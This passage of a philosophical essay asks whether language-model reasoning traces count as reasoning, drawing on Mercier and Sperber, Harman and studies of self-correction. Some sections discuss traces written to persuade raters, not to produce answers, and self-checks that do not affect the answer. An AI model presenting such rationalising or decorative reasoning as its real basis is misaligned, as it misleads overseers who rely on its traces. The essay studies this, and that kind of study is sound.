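In a commentary published with Mercier and Sperber's article, the psychologist Christopher Wolfe argued that people are poor at arguing even when arguing is the task. In one set of studies, 37% of students failed to reject unsupported arguments. In another, people agreed more with the claim that Paul should walk to the shop when the stated reason was that exercise can lead to immortality. Mercier and Sperber reply that many such studies test whether people can analyse arguments, and that people don't need this skill to argue, just as they don't need to be able to parse sentences to speak. They add that bad reasons mostly fail to persuade people who care about the outcome.

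Wolfe's better objection is that one-sidedness makes arguments less persuasive. In his experiments, readers were more convinced by authors who presented the other side and rebutted it. If reasoning evolved to persuade, it is odd that it leaves out the other side. Mercier and Sperber answer that writing an essay is no more a basic skill of argument than writing a novel is a basic skill of language. This is fair for conversation, where the other person supplies the objections, but a trace is more like an essay because the model usually finishes it before anyone can object.

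In *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, the philosopher Dogramaci (2020) asks how a speaker benefits from making others believe what she already believes. She might gain from persuading them of whatever suits her, true or false, but a bias towards her own beliefs doesn't help with that. Sharing her beliefs may even harm her, since convincing others that food is in a certain place may leave less for her. Mercier and Sperber (2011) had said that people argue for whatever they benefit from having others believe. This fits a case where Martin gains if Sarah agrees to live in Brooklyn, but it doesn't explain a bias towards beliefs that bring the speaker no benefit when shared. Dogramaci also doubts that managing one's reputation is a plausible evolutionary function.

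Another objection is that good arguments don't always win. In one problem, a man buys a horse, sells it at a profit, buys it back for more than he sold it for, and sells it at a profit again. Some people wrongly subtract the rise in price between the first sale and the second purchase from his profit. Laura Macchi and Maria Bagassi found that showing these people the right calculation didn't change their minds unless the explanation also addressed that mistake. In *Replies to Critics*, Mercier and Sperber point out that these people didn't discuss the problem in a group, and that their own reasoning already included the right calculation. They concede that the theory would be in trouble if argument failed more often than it worked, or if people were deeply biased against reasons that challenge their views.

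### What training selects for

The evolutionary story can't apply to language models, but training also preserves some effects and not others. Suppose that developers train a model on human approval. They show people two replies to a question, ask which is better, and make replies like the preferred one more likely, often with the help of a second model that imitates the people's judgments. If a reply includes a rationale, training favours rationales that raise

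P(rater approves | question, rationale, answer)

If developers instead reward only a correct final answer, training favours traces that raise

P(answer is correct | question, trace)

When a model is trained on human approval, the rater judges the rationale as well as the answer. The rationale only has to convince her, and need not have produced the answer. A rater who checks every step will select for sound arguments, but one in a hurry may select for fluent and confident ones. Similarly, Mercier and Sperber's speaker needs reasons just good enough for her listener.

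A trace that only serves to get the answer right doesn't have to convince anyone. Rewarding only correct answers made valid search records rarer in one of Valmeekam and colleagues' maze models. Such training is closer to the traditional view that the purpose of reasoning is to improve the thinker's own conclusions.

If a model has memorized that 17 × 24 is 408, approval training may still reward it for writing the partial products 340 and 68 first, because readers like to see working, whereas training on correctness gives it no reward for doing so. If the model needs those steps to find the product, both kinds of training can reward them. A written step is therefore better evidence of how the model got its answer when no rater has judged the step, although it may also be harder to read.

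Real models often undergo both kinds of training. OpenAI tried to keep o1's raw trace free from pressure to please by not training it to suit users' preferences. But the same network writes the trace and the reply, so habits rewarded in one could carry over to the other. Models also learn to write from human text, much of which people wrote to convince someone, so a trace can sound like a justification even if nobody rewarded it for being convincing.

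### Models as authors and judges

In Arcuschin and colleagues' mathematics tests, some models later rejected illogical steps they had written, much as people rejected their own arguments in the swapped-argument experiment. This shows only that models sometimes judge steps better than they write them. To show that they generally do, we would also need to know how often they reject their own good steps and accept their own bad ones.

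*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* found that models can also favour an answer because it is labelled as their own. Similarly, the people who estimated life expectancy gave extra weight to a figure because they thought it was theirs.

The swapped-argument experiment would be easy to run on a model. In a new conversation, a model without stored memory has no record of writing the argument, so the experimenter doesn't need a trick to disguise its source. She can show the model both good and bad arguments it wrote, labelling each as its own in some runs and as another model's in others. To avoid the weakness in Trouche and colleagues' design, she should ask only whether the reasons support the conclusion, without attributing a rival answer to the model.

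If D were higher for arguments labelled as another model's, the model would be more discerning about other people's reasons, as Mercier and Sperber think we are. If the model accepted more of the arguments labelled as its own but D stayed the same, that would show only a bias towards the label. In either case, a D well above zero would suggest that the model can tell when reasons support a conclusion, provided it couldn't recognize the true conclusions without the reasons.

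### A justification can still be reasoning

A trace written to justify an answer can still be reasoning. Finding a consideration that supports a claim, and judging it good enough to offer, is a use of reason even if you already believed the claim. If Mercier and Sperber are right that justification is one of the purposes of reasoning, then excluding such traces would also exclude most human reasoning.

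A person can give a reason for a claim without inferring the claim from it. Martin may want the Brooklyn flat before he thinks of his commute, and then he finds a reason but doesn't draw his conclusion from it. Sarah does draw a conclusion when she hears about line A and changes her route. A justificatory trace could be like either case, so calling it justificatory doesn't settle whether the model infers its answer.

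The need to justify can also determine the answer. Mercier describes how people with conflicting intuitions often choose whatever is easiest to defend. Shoppers find it hard to justify buying a device with fewer features at the same price, so they often buy one with features they don't need and end up less satisfied. The justification affects the choice, because a shopper who couldn't point to the extra features might have bought the simpler device. Training a model for approval could similarly lead it to give the answer that is easiest to defend. The answer would then depend on the written steps, even though they were produced to persuade a reader.

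### When no one holds the writer to the reasons

In Mercier and Sperber's account, people can be lazy about their own reasons because other people scrutinize them. If Martin gives a poor excuse, Sarah can object, remember it and tell her friends. He then has to find a better reason or lose some credibility with Sarah and her friends.

*Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* describes what people may do to protect that credit. Experimenters told participants the surprising but correct answer to a reasoning problem, and the participants accepted it on the experimenters' authority. When the participants had to convince someone else, they made up bad arguments, and none mentioned the experimenters. A model does much the same when it follows a professor's opinion without citing it. But the participants faced a listener who could reject a bad argument and ask how they really knew.

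A model's trace often has no such listener. Companies hide many raw traces, and a model without stored memory won't remember a bad argument in its next conversation. If the model has a reputation, losing it mostly hurts the developer. Raters in approval training do penalize the model, but they usually score a whole reply instead of objecting to a particular step, and the model can't respond. Training may therefore teach it which reasons people accept without requiring it to stand by them.

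People also reason alone, for example in diaries, and Mercier and Sperber count this as reasoning, though as a by-product of a social ability. A diarist has learned from years of argument what it is like to have someone reject her reasons. A model has learned from the writing of people like her, including many records of such arguments, but it has not faced the consequences itself. Within a conversation, a user can still hold the model to what it has written, in something like Brandom's sense of commitment, by objecting to a step and seeing whether the model defends, replaces or abandons it.

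## Changing one's view versus presenting an argument

When Martin tells Sarah that subway line A isn't working, he gives her an argument for taking line B. Sarah then drops her plan to take line A and decides to take line B. The philosopher Gilbert Harman thought that people often confuse giving an argument with changing one's view, and his book *Change in View* (1986) is about changing one's view. For Harman, an argument is a structure of premises, steps and a conclusion, which can be written down. Reasoning is the activity of changing what one believes or intends.

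A trace can have the structure of an argument even if the model doesn't change its view. Writing the trace is reasoning in Harman's sense only if it changes the model's beliefs or intentions. That seems impossible if those beliefs are in the weights, the numbers set during training, because the weights stay the same while the model writes.

### Dropping a premise

Harman (1984) points out in *Logic and Reasoning* that modus ponens concerns only what p and "if p then q" imply, and no rule about what to believe follows from it directly. Broome's observer believes that if platypuses lay eggs, they are not mammals, and she has just seen one lay an egg. Suppose she then reads in a good zoology book that platypuses are mammals. Her premises still imply that they aren't, but she shouldn't believe that conclusion. She should give up a premise, and the conditional is easier to give up because she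 saw the platypus lay the egg.

A person can use modus ponens to find that her beliefs conflict, but not to decide which one to drop. Harman advises making one's beliefs fit together while changing as little as possible. He also allows that someone with no time to sort out a contradiction may have to live with it for a while. There may be no point in adding even a true conclusion to one's beliefs, because nobody can remember everything her beliefs imply.

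In *Notes on Practical Reasoning*, Harman (2011) adds that we don't normally call giving up a belief "inferring". Someone can stop believing the conditional without coming to believe that it is false, and then her reasoning has no conclusion to write after a "therefore". Such reasoning doesn't fit easily into Broome's account, in which reasoning ends in a new attitude.

The order of an argument can also differ from the order in which someone changed her mind. Harman describes experiments in which people gave their opinions on general questions, such as how far to trust a certain kind of eyewitness identification, and then decided a difficult court case that depended on those questions. They reached different verdicts, but most were very confident in their own, and their opinions on the general questions had shifted too. Harman explains this with a model in which people adjust many beliefs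 at once until they fit together. A juror might then argue that such identifications are reliable, that the witness identified the defendant, and that he is therefore guilty, even though reaching that verdict had helped strengthen her belief in the first premise.

### Search and explanation

A reasoning model often writes a long search followed by a short, tidy explanation. Suppose someone asks whether 221 is prime, and the model's trace is:

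> 221 looks prime. If it is, no smaller prime divides it. 2, 3 and 5 don't. Try 7: 7 × 31 = 217, no. Try 11: 11 × 20 = 220, no. Try 13: 13 × 17 = 221. So it isn't prime.

Its final answer is "221 is not prime, because 221 = 13 × 17."

This search has the form of Harman's example. The model starts with p (221 is prime) and "if p then q", where q is that no smaller prime divides 221. It finds that q is false and drops p.

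| Text | Change of view it could record | In the final answer? |
|---|---|---|
| "221 looks prime" | A tentative belief, later dropped | No |
| "Try 7", "Try 11" | Intentions to test a number, carried out and finished with | No |
| "217, no", "220, no" | New beliefs, of no further use | No |
| "13 × 17 = 221. So it isn't prime" | A new belief that displaces the first one | Yes, as premise and conclusion |

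The final answer presents an argument to a reader. Leaving out the dead ends makes the argument better, but the reader then can't tell whether the model ever leaned the other way. The model could still change its view while writing the answer, for instance if setting out the steps exposed a gap in the argument.

A model's written search for an answer may not record a real change of view. A crime novelist who knows the murderer from the first page still writes the detective's false leads, and a model could have learned to write false starts in the same way. In Scalena and colleagues' experiment, gpt-oss-20b often switched answers partway through its traces, which is some evidence that real changes do occur. But it also kept hedging after it had settled on an answer, so the wording of the search is a poor guide to when its view changed.

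Suppositions are hard to classify for a similar reason. A textbook proof that the square root of 2 is irrational starts by supposing that it is rational, though the author never believed this. A model that writes "Suppose 221 is prime" may be leaning toward that answer or just starting a proof, depending on what it would have answered at that point.

A trace also differs from a mind in that it only grows. If the model writes "221 looks prime" and later concludes the opposite, the original line stays in the text, where later passes can read it. The model can write "wait" and retract the line but can't remove it, so dropping the belief has to mean no longer relying on that line.

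The intermediate lines can still affect what it is reasonable to conclude. In a review of Harman's book, Feldman (1989) considers a case in which P obviously implies Q and Q obviously implies R, but P doesn't obviously imply R. He uses it to defend a rule that Harman rejects, that people should believe the obvious consequences of what they believe. Under this rule, someone who believes only P should believe Q, but the rule doesn't require her to believe R until she has accepted Q, even though an argument connects P to R whether or not anyone accepts Q. If writing a line amounts to accepting it, a model could get from P to R in this way by writing Q in its trace.

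### Stoljar and Zhang's argument

Some philosophers deny that there is any view to change. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue as follows:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. Therefore, ChatGPT does not think.

*How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) sets out the reasons behind Stoljar and Zhang's premises. They count a thinker as rational if the beliefs it starts from entail or support its conclusions in most cases. They hold that any beliefs ChatGPT started from would be about patterns in the use of words, and nothing about where Baltimore is follows from facts about the word "Baltimore". If its conclusions were also about words, it might reason correctly, but only about words. In support of the first premise, they accept that people make plenty of mistakes, but think that if a supposed thinker's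 evidence never supported its conclusions, it would be better to say that it doesn't think than that it thinks so badly.

A network can learn more from text than the second premise implies. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without the rules or a picture of the board. Researchers trained a separate program to judge from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, and it was wrong only 1.7% of the time. So a network that has seen only strings of symbols can carry information about the board those symbols describe.

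Gottlieb and colleagues instead attack the first premise. They argue that an irrational thinker makes incorrect inferences, that an incorrect inference is still an inference, and that inferring is thinking. They are right, but this doesn't refute the premise. Stoljar and Zhang suppose that nobody mostly infers badly, and that could be true even if anyone who did so would be thinking. A better objection is that a thinker might make no inferences at all, and so be neither rational nor irrational. Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that this is true of language models, if they think.

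### Thinking by association

Learning a new fact doesn't weaken an association, such as the one between bananas and yellow. Gottlieb and colleagues borrow an example from Mandelbaum about someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish. The smell will keep making her feel sick even if she learns that someone had poisoned that portion.

Associative links weaken through extinction, in which one thing keeps appearing without the other, or counterconditioning, which attaches an opposite reward or penalty. Gottlieb and colleagues propose that a transition between thoughts is associative if only these methods, and not reasons, can directly change it. They then review the ways to change a language model's behavior.

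They see further training on text as similar to extinction. A model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" would follow "sleep" with "furiously", but would gradually stop doing so during further training on all of Wikipedia. They see training on human ratings as similar to counterconditioning, because low scores teach a model not to tell users that their question is stupid. Changing the temperature affects every transition between words at once, so its effects provide no evidence about any particular transition.

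This is weaker evidence than it seems, because how someone learns an ability doesn't determine what she learns. A pupil who learns to multiply by having a teacher mark her answers right or wrong still learns a rule. Similar training gave one small network a procedure for following variable assignments that worked whatever the variables were.

Conversation is the hard case for their view. If a model thinks that Baltimore is the capital of Texas and a user writes that Baltimore isn't in Texas, the model may change its answer at once. A model that reads that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7 can also work out that 4 goes with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this doesn't look much like associative learning. Their argument that it isn't a response to reasons either has four steps:

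1. A consideration can be a thinker's reason for changing her mind only if she believes it.
2. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights.
3. Conversation doesn't change the weights.
4. Therefore, nothing a user writes can become the model's reason for changing its answer.

They also consider whether conversation could rationally change a model's thinking by shifting its attention. But on the account of attention they discuss, a shift is rational or irrational only if an inference controls it, so we would have to know whether the model infers before we could judge whether the shift is rational.

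### What this implies for the trace

Gottlieb and colleagues discuss what users write, not what a model writes for itself. But like a user's message, a line in the trace is input to later forward passes and leaves the weights unchanged. If their argument works, the model can't come to believe "13 × 17 = 221" by writing it, so that line can't be its reason for concluding that 221 isn't prime.

One exception is that the line could recall a belief the model already had, if it had learned in training that 13 × 17 is 221. The argument is therefore strongest against traces that reach something new. If the argument is right, these traces, which models need most, contain the least inference. In the cup problem, for example, no arrangement after the first swap could be a belief, although each line depends on the one before.

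Because its weights are fixed, the model is as likely as before to start by writing that 221 looks prime if it gets the question in a new conversation with no stored memory of the first. So writing the trace produced no lasting change of view. Whether it produced a temporary one depends on whether a model's beliefs are in its weights, which is the second step of the argument.

### Beliefs outside the weights

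One reply is that the model holds its new beliefs in its context, which is its current input text. This fits part of Harman's account. In *Change in view* (2008), a reprinted extract from his book, someone explicitly believes a thing if her "memory" contains an appropriate representation of it, and a model's context serves as a kind of memory. But the context also contains the user's mistakes, quotations, suppositions and lines that the model has abandoned. At the end of the trace above, it contains both "221 looks prime" and "it isn't prime". Being in the context therefore can't be enough for belief, and the reply needs an account of how the model treats one line as true and another as rejected.

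Another reply does not rely on belief. The economist Bonanno distinguishes learning that something is so from supposing it, which means working out what one believes would be the case if it were so. A lawyer can work out what follows from the other side's story without believing any of it. The model might likewise reason from what the user wrote without accepting it. The lawyer's case shows that the first step of the argument is too strict about inference in general, though supposing something without changing one's mind is at most a limiting case of what Harman means by reasoning. The reply also doesn't cover the last line of the trace, where the model drops the supposition and asserts that 221 isn't prime. And the model would have to keep track of what it was supposing, but its weights can't record that any more than they can store a new belief.

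The remaining reply is that the model holds new beliefs in its activations. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that these temporary states, which they distinguish from the weights, refer to things in the world and can be true or false. The cache preserves some of them for later passes, so they can last as long as the conversation does. Gottlieb and colleagues cite the philosopher David Chalmers for the claim that a model's beliefs, as standing states, are plausibly in its weights. That claim allows for temporary judgments elsewhere, which Gottlieb and colleagues count as thoughts. They give no reason why a judgment has to become a standing belief before anyone can draw a conclusion from it. Someone whose brain injury prevents her from forming lasting memories can still correct herself when she hears that Baltimore isn't in Texas.

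Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's experiments support this reply. When they swapped activations in Qwen3-4B, the model's answer usually changed to match. Their prompts were about invented names, so the model can't have learned the facts in training. The activations therefore carried the information that produced its answers, and that information was specific to the conversation.

So fixed weights don't rule out a change of view within a conversation. That leaves open whether the temporary states are beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein think that belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for such dispositions inconclusive. Chalmers uses "propositional interpretability" to mean finding out which attitudes, such as beliefs and desires, an AI system is using. Doing this for a trace would require examining the activations as well as the weights.

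A simpler test is whether the new view affects more than the line that states it. After the model writes its trace about 221, an experimenter could ask it to list the primes between 200 and 230. If the model leaves 221 off this list but often includes it when asked in a fresh conversation, it is using the result of its earlier reasoning, even though "221 looks prime" is still in its context.

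## Self-correction and backtracking as responsiveness to reasons

The trace about 221 starts with a guess that the model later drops. Models also take back steps that they had stated outright. Suppose the specimen had contained a mistake:

> 17 × 20 = 350. 17 × 4 = 68. Therefore 418. Wait, 17 × 20 is 340. So 408.

After "Wait", the model writes a new line to replace the one with 350. It then redoes the addition, which relied on 350, and keeps 68. A person who did this would withdraw a premise and the conclusion she had based on it, and Broome's account requires a reasoner to be disposed to do so. But the same words could come from a habit of occasionally writing "Wait", whether or not anything is wrong.

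### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rewards for a correct final answer and the right format, not for checking its work. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and at one point its use of "wait" suddenly increased. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) calls this an "aha moment" and illustrates it with a trace about the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. Partway through, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the start.

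The published passage doesn't show the model correcting anything. The lines before "Wait" are right, and afterwards the model begins by squaring both sides again. DeepSeek left out part of the trace, so the missing lines may contain a mistake.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek turned into R1-Zero, already wrote "Aha" and "wait" in some of its answers to 500 maths questions. R1-Zero reflected more often, but this didn't necessarily make its answers more accurate. That is weak evidence that the checks don't help, because a model may check more when a question is hard. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) lists similar findings for other base models. It also mentions a report that self-checking emerged during the training of a trillion-parameter model, but the report doesn't say how often the base model already used words like "wait".

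Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have strengthened something the model had learned from text. Self-correction doesn't require the word "wait". According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 often reconsiders after writing "alternatively". *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes a similarly trained model that corrected itself without announcing an aha moment.

### Hits and false alarms

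A model that responds to reasons should retract wrong steps and keep correct ones. Let H be the share of wrong steps it retracts (hits) and F the share of correct steps it retracts (false alarms). H − F is the same measure as D in the swapped-argument experiment, applied to steps instead of answers.

Suppose some traces contain 1,000 steps, of which 100 are wrong.

| How the model behaves | Wrong steps retracted (of 100) | Right steps retracted (of 900) | H − F |
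|---|---|---|---|
| Never retracts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Writes "wait" after 30% of steps at random and retracts each of them | 30 | 270 | 0 |
| Retracts every step | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| Writes "wait" after 30% of steps at random, then checks them well | 27 | 9 | 26 points |
| Checks whenever something is wrong, with a few slips | 80 | 18 | 78 points |

The model that retracts at random makes 300 retractions, and 30 of them catch real errors. That is 10%, the same as the share of wrong steps in the traces, but someone who saw only those 30 traces would be impressed.

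The table counts retractions, not uses of the word "wait", so a model that writes "wait", checks a correct step and keeps it has not raised a false alarm. In the fourth row, errors are related to what the model does after writing "wait", but not to whether it writes the word.

Step-by-step scoring also measures whether the model revises the right step. If it flags 418 as wrong but rewrites the correct line "17 × 4 = 68" instead of the line with 350, it has missed one error and raised one false alarm.

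Researchers still have to decide what counts as a retraction. When Jia and Mu reclassified the edited traces that still reached the right answer, the share classed as silent bypasses ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the judge's instructions.

### Asking a model to check its answer

Early attempts to get models to correct themselves often failed because the models wrongly flagged correct answers as mistakes. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer and then answer again, without outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

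They conclude that the models couldn't properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. The GPT-4 result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If a is the share of answers that were right at first, c the share of wrong answers that the model fixes and f the share of right answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − af

GPT-4 got 95.5% of answers right before self-correction, so to avoid losing accuracy, the percentage of wrong answers it fixed had to be about 21 times the percentage of right answers it spoiled. A model with the same initial accuracy that fixed half of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5% of its right ones would lose about 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, even though it could tell right answers from wrong ones quite well.

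The common-sense result is harder to excuse. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1%, so it must have changed almost half of its right answers to wrong ones, or more if it also corrected some wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often seemed relevant to the question, so the prompt to reconsider may have biased the model toward choosing one.

Some earlier studies reported gains from self-correction, but they stopped the process as soon as an answer matched the answer key. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. The model could not mistakenly revise a right answer, because the process had already stopped.

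These models are now obsolete. A later benchmark, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, found that self-correction methods can improve accuracy, though some of the methods it tested use outside feedback or further training.

### Other people's errors and one's own

A model may fail to correct an error because it can't recognize it, or because it doesn't look. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these possibilities by showing models the same error in two places. Sometimes the error was in the user's message, and sometimes it was in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continued. For example, the text might say that 1 + 1 is 3. Tsui defines the blind spot as

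1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own ÷ accuracy when it is the user's)

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Tsui also found that adding "Wait" after the error in the model's reply reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The table gives the share of cases that ended in the right answer.

| Where the error appeared | Trivial questions | Word problems | Errors from real model solutions |
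|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| In the model's own reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| In its own reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

Adding "But" or "However" also helped, though mostly less. The models must already have been able to find the right answers, since one added word contains no information about what had gone wrong.

Part of the explanation may be that when the model's reply already ended in "The answer is 3", the model could simply stop there, as it did in Tsui's example, whereas "Wait" makes stopping unnatural. But Tsui also found that the activations of two models differed between the user's text and their own. In Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting the average difference from the activations raised the share of its own errors that it overcame on the word problems from 2% to as much as 31%. A random change of the same size had almost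 no effect. "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to work in some other way. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that methods for improving self-correction don't explain why writing a token makes a model less able to detect a mistake in it.

The blind spot also appears in tasks that need a trace. When Tsui's text contained a mistake about shuffled objects, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 99.6% of the time if the mistake was the user's and 9.6% if it was its own. In Xin's box task, Qwen3-14B mostly kept tracking from a planted wrong arrangement, so it may have failed to look back rather than been unable to notice the error.

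This resembles how people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own, but Tsui's main tests can't establish that models are stricter too. Every text in them contained an error, so they don't measure how often a model objects to correct text. Before correcting the word problems, the reasoning model QwQ-32B started with "Wait" 72.5% of the time, which would mean little if it did so just as often after a correct solution. On about half of the trivial questions, such as which of two numbers is larger, a model could correct the error by always switching to the other number.

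The word problems are better evidence, because a model can't get the right total just by rejecting a wrong one. But it could still get the right answer without finding the faulty step, by ignoring the old solution and solving the problem again. Tsui cites a 2024 study by Gladys Tyen and colleagues, who found that models were poor at locating errors but could correct them once told where to look.

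Tsui's results also depend on planting errors that the models could easily recognize. When Tsui presented models' own errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may not have been able to recognize the rest, so a larger blind spot for planted errors doesn't mean that models overlook most of their real mistakes for the same reason.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces overcame 88.9% of the user's errors in the word problems and 91.6% of its own. So models can correct their own text without an experimenter adding a word, at least when the text contains an error.

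### Checks that don't affect the answer

A model may write out a check and then ignore it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much individual steps affect the answer. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately and recorded how far its confidence in its original answer moved. They did this with the earlier steps intact and again with the numbers in those steps altered, and averaged the size of the two effects:

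score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

In the altered version, a correct self-check could lead the model back to the right answer. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, which means that changing it moves the model's confidence by an average of at most half a percentage point.

A 2026 revision of the study covers newer models. On the MATH competition problems, decorative steps made up nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. These figures include all kinds of steps, and most of the decorative ones were ordinary calculations, so we can't infer from them what share of self-checks had little effect.

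In one trace, a model had already worked out that the side of an octagon was 4.14 inches when it wrote "Wait, but let me compute 10√2 − 10 more accurately" and got 4.14 again. Each sentence of this check scored below 0.005.

As with Scalena and colleagues' late rechecks, this could still have been a real check that found nothing wrong. An example from Nemotron3-Nano is more troubling. The model had simplified an expression to cot x and checked the result. When Zhao and colleagues altered the check to give a different expression, the model's confidence in cot x changed by less than a hundred-billionth. A person whose check disagreed with her answer would normally hesitate. She might then decide that the check was at fault, but the model had to answer immediately, so it could not compare the two results in writing. Even so, one would expect a working check to lower its confidence a little.

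Zhao and colleagues also collected cases in which a model's check was correct but the model followed earlier wrong numbers instead. They found a direction in the activations that distinguished influential steps from decorative ones, and shifted the activations at the check in that direction. At best, this recovered the right answer in about 51% of cases. In another test, the same shift at a planted error led a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to abandon a right answer in 55% of cases. The shift makes a model follow a step whether the step is good or bad, so it does not make the model responsive to reasons.

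### Learning to check

The rival explanation for self-correction is that models have learned a habit. Human writing contains "wait" followed by corrections, models imitate it, and reinforcement learning strengthens the habit because it leads to more right answers. On this explanation, a model can appear to correct itself without withdrawing a premise.

Tsui's study supports this account of where the behaviour comes from. In most of the datasets for training ordinary chat models, the typical example contained no correction words. In two sets of traces from reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one set and 170 in the other. After Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 traces of this kind, it went from overcoming 2% of its own errors on the word problems to 36%. More than 98% of the traces weren't about maths, so the model had mostly learned to correct itself rather than to do maths.

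People also learn to check their work. A pupil may start checking her subtractions by adding because her teacher takes off marks for slips, and after a while she does it without thinking. The marks explain why she has the habit, but she crosses out a particular line because that line is wrong. If a model's habit is sensitive to errors in the same way, its training history is no reason to deny that it responds to them. Explaining a retraction as habit rules out responsiveness only if the model would have retracted the step just as readily had it been right.

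Inference therefore requires a high H − F, but a high H − F isn't enough. A supermarket till rejects a misread barcode because the last digit doesn't fit the others. It catches most errors with hardly any false alarms, but nobody thinks it has withdrawn its endorsement of anything. In the corrected specimen, the model gives up 418 as well as 350 but keeps 68, so what it retracts depends on which lines support which. This looks much more like a person giving up a premise, provided the model does it reliably and not just in selected traces.

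An experimenter could also take away the reason for a retraction. Suppose a model retracts the line "9 + 5 = 2" and the conclusion it drew from that line, and a user then explains that the sum is about hours on a twelve-hour clock. If the model retracted the line because it was false, it should now restore both the line and the conclusion. If the user had explained the clock at the start, the model should not have retracted the line at all. A model that still retracted it would be reacting to what mistakes usually look like.

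## Inner speech as a model for written machine reasoning

People often correct themselves silently, much as models do in writing. Someone counting her change might think, "Fifteen. No, that's a two-pound coin, so sixteen." Philosophers and psychologists call this inner speech. If people reason by talking to themselves, and a model's written trace is the same kind of talk, then writing a trace may be reasoning too.

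Researchers often compare written machine reasoning to inner speech. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers writes that chain of thought seems at least analogous to thinking out loud, where spoken steps feed back into a person's reasoning. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) likens hidden reasoning traces to an inner monologue, and *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) attributes "irreplaceable importance" to inner speech in human rational thinking. But philosophers disagree about whether inner speech is thinking, helps people think, or only expresses thoughts they already have.

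### What inner speech might do

The Soviet psychologist Vygotsky (1934), in *Thinking and Speaking*, traced inner speech back to conversation. Young children often talk aloud to nobody in particular. Jean Piaget thought this reflected their self-centred thinking and faded as they grew out of it. Vygotsky thought children were talking to themselves in a way they had learned from talking with others, and that this speech later became silent. He noted that children talked to themselves more when a task became difficult, and stopped at about the age when inner speech began to develop.

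Vygotsky found that children talked to themselves less when they had less contact with others, which is the opposite of what Piaget's theory implies. When he put them with deaf children or speakers of a foreign language, in most cases they stopped talking to themselves completely. Such talk fell to about a sixth of its earlier level when he put them among strangers or on their own, and to a fifth when loud noise drowned them out or they could only whisper. These results suggest that talking to oneself begins as a social habit. They are weaker evidence that the habit becomes inner speech, because Vygotsky had to infer what inner speech was like from what children said aloud.

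Vygotsky thought inner speech was abbreviated, not just ordinary speech without the sound. People at a bus stop say "Coming", not "The bus for which we are waiting is coming", because everyone knows what they are talking about. A person always knows what she is thinking about, so in inner speech she can leave out almost everything except what is new. Vygotsky called inner speech largely "thinking in pure meanings", and held that thoughts take shape through words.

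According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023), the philosopher Peter Carruthers suggested in 2002 and 2006 that silent sentences combine the results of separate mental systems. A person might combine a fact about position with a fact about colour in "It's left of the blue wall", and her other mental systems could then use the whole sentence. By 2009, he held that such a sentence expresses a judgment but isn't the judgment itself, and that by saying it silently, a person finds out what she already believes.

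Keith Frankish gives words a larger part in thinking. In his example, someone is deciding whether to go to a party with colleagues. She asks herself what it will be like, and automatic processes recall earlier parties and predict that an annoying man called Henry will be there. She says this to herself, which prompts an automatic estimate of how much effort Henry would be, and she concludes that she won't go. Frankish counts these sentences as parts of her thinking, and he also thinks a silent sentence can be a commitment. If she tells herself she will go to the gym today, she takes on something like an obligation to plan and reason accordingly.

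Wade Munroe gives the example of mental arithmetic. Someone who will need a six later in a sum may keep repeating "six" to herself. On the theory of memory Munroe uses, this stores only the sound, so she has to interpret it as a number when she needs it. He therefore argues that inner speech is essential to such reasoning, but he does not conclude that it is part of the reasoning.

Others think the words come after the thought. In Willem Levelt's theory of speech production, a speaker starts with a message that has a conceptual structure but no words. Ray Jackendoff holds that people are conscious only of the sounds of their inner speech, and that the thinking itself is unconscious.

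### Blocking inner speech

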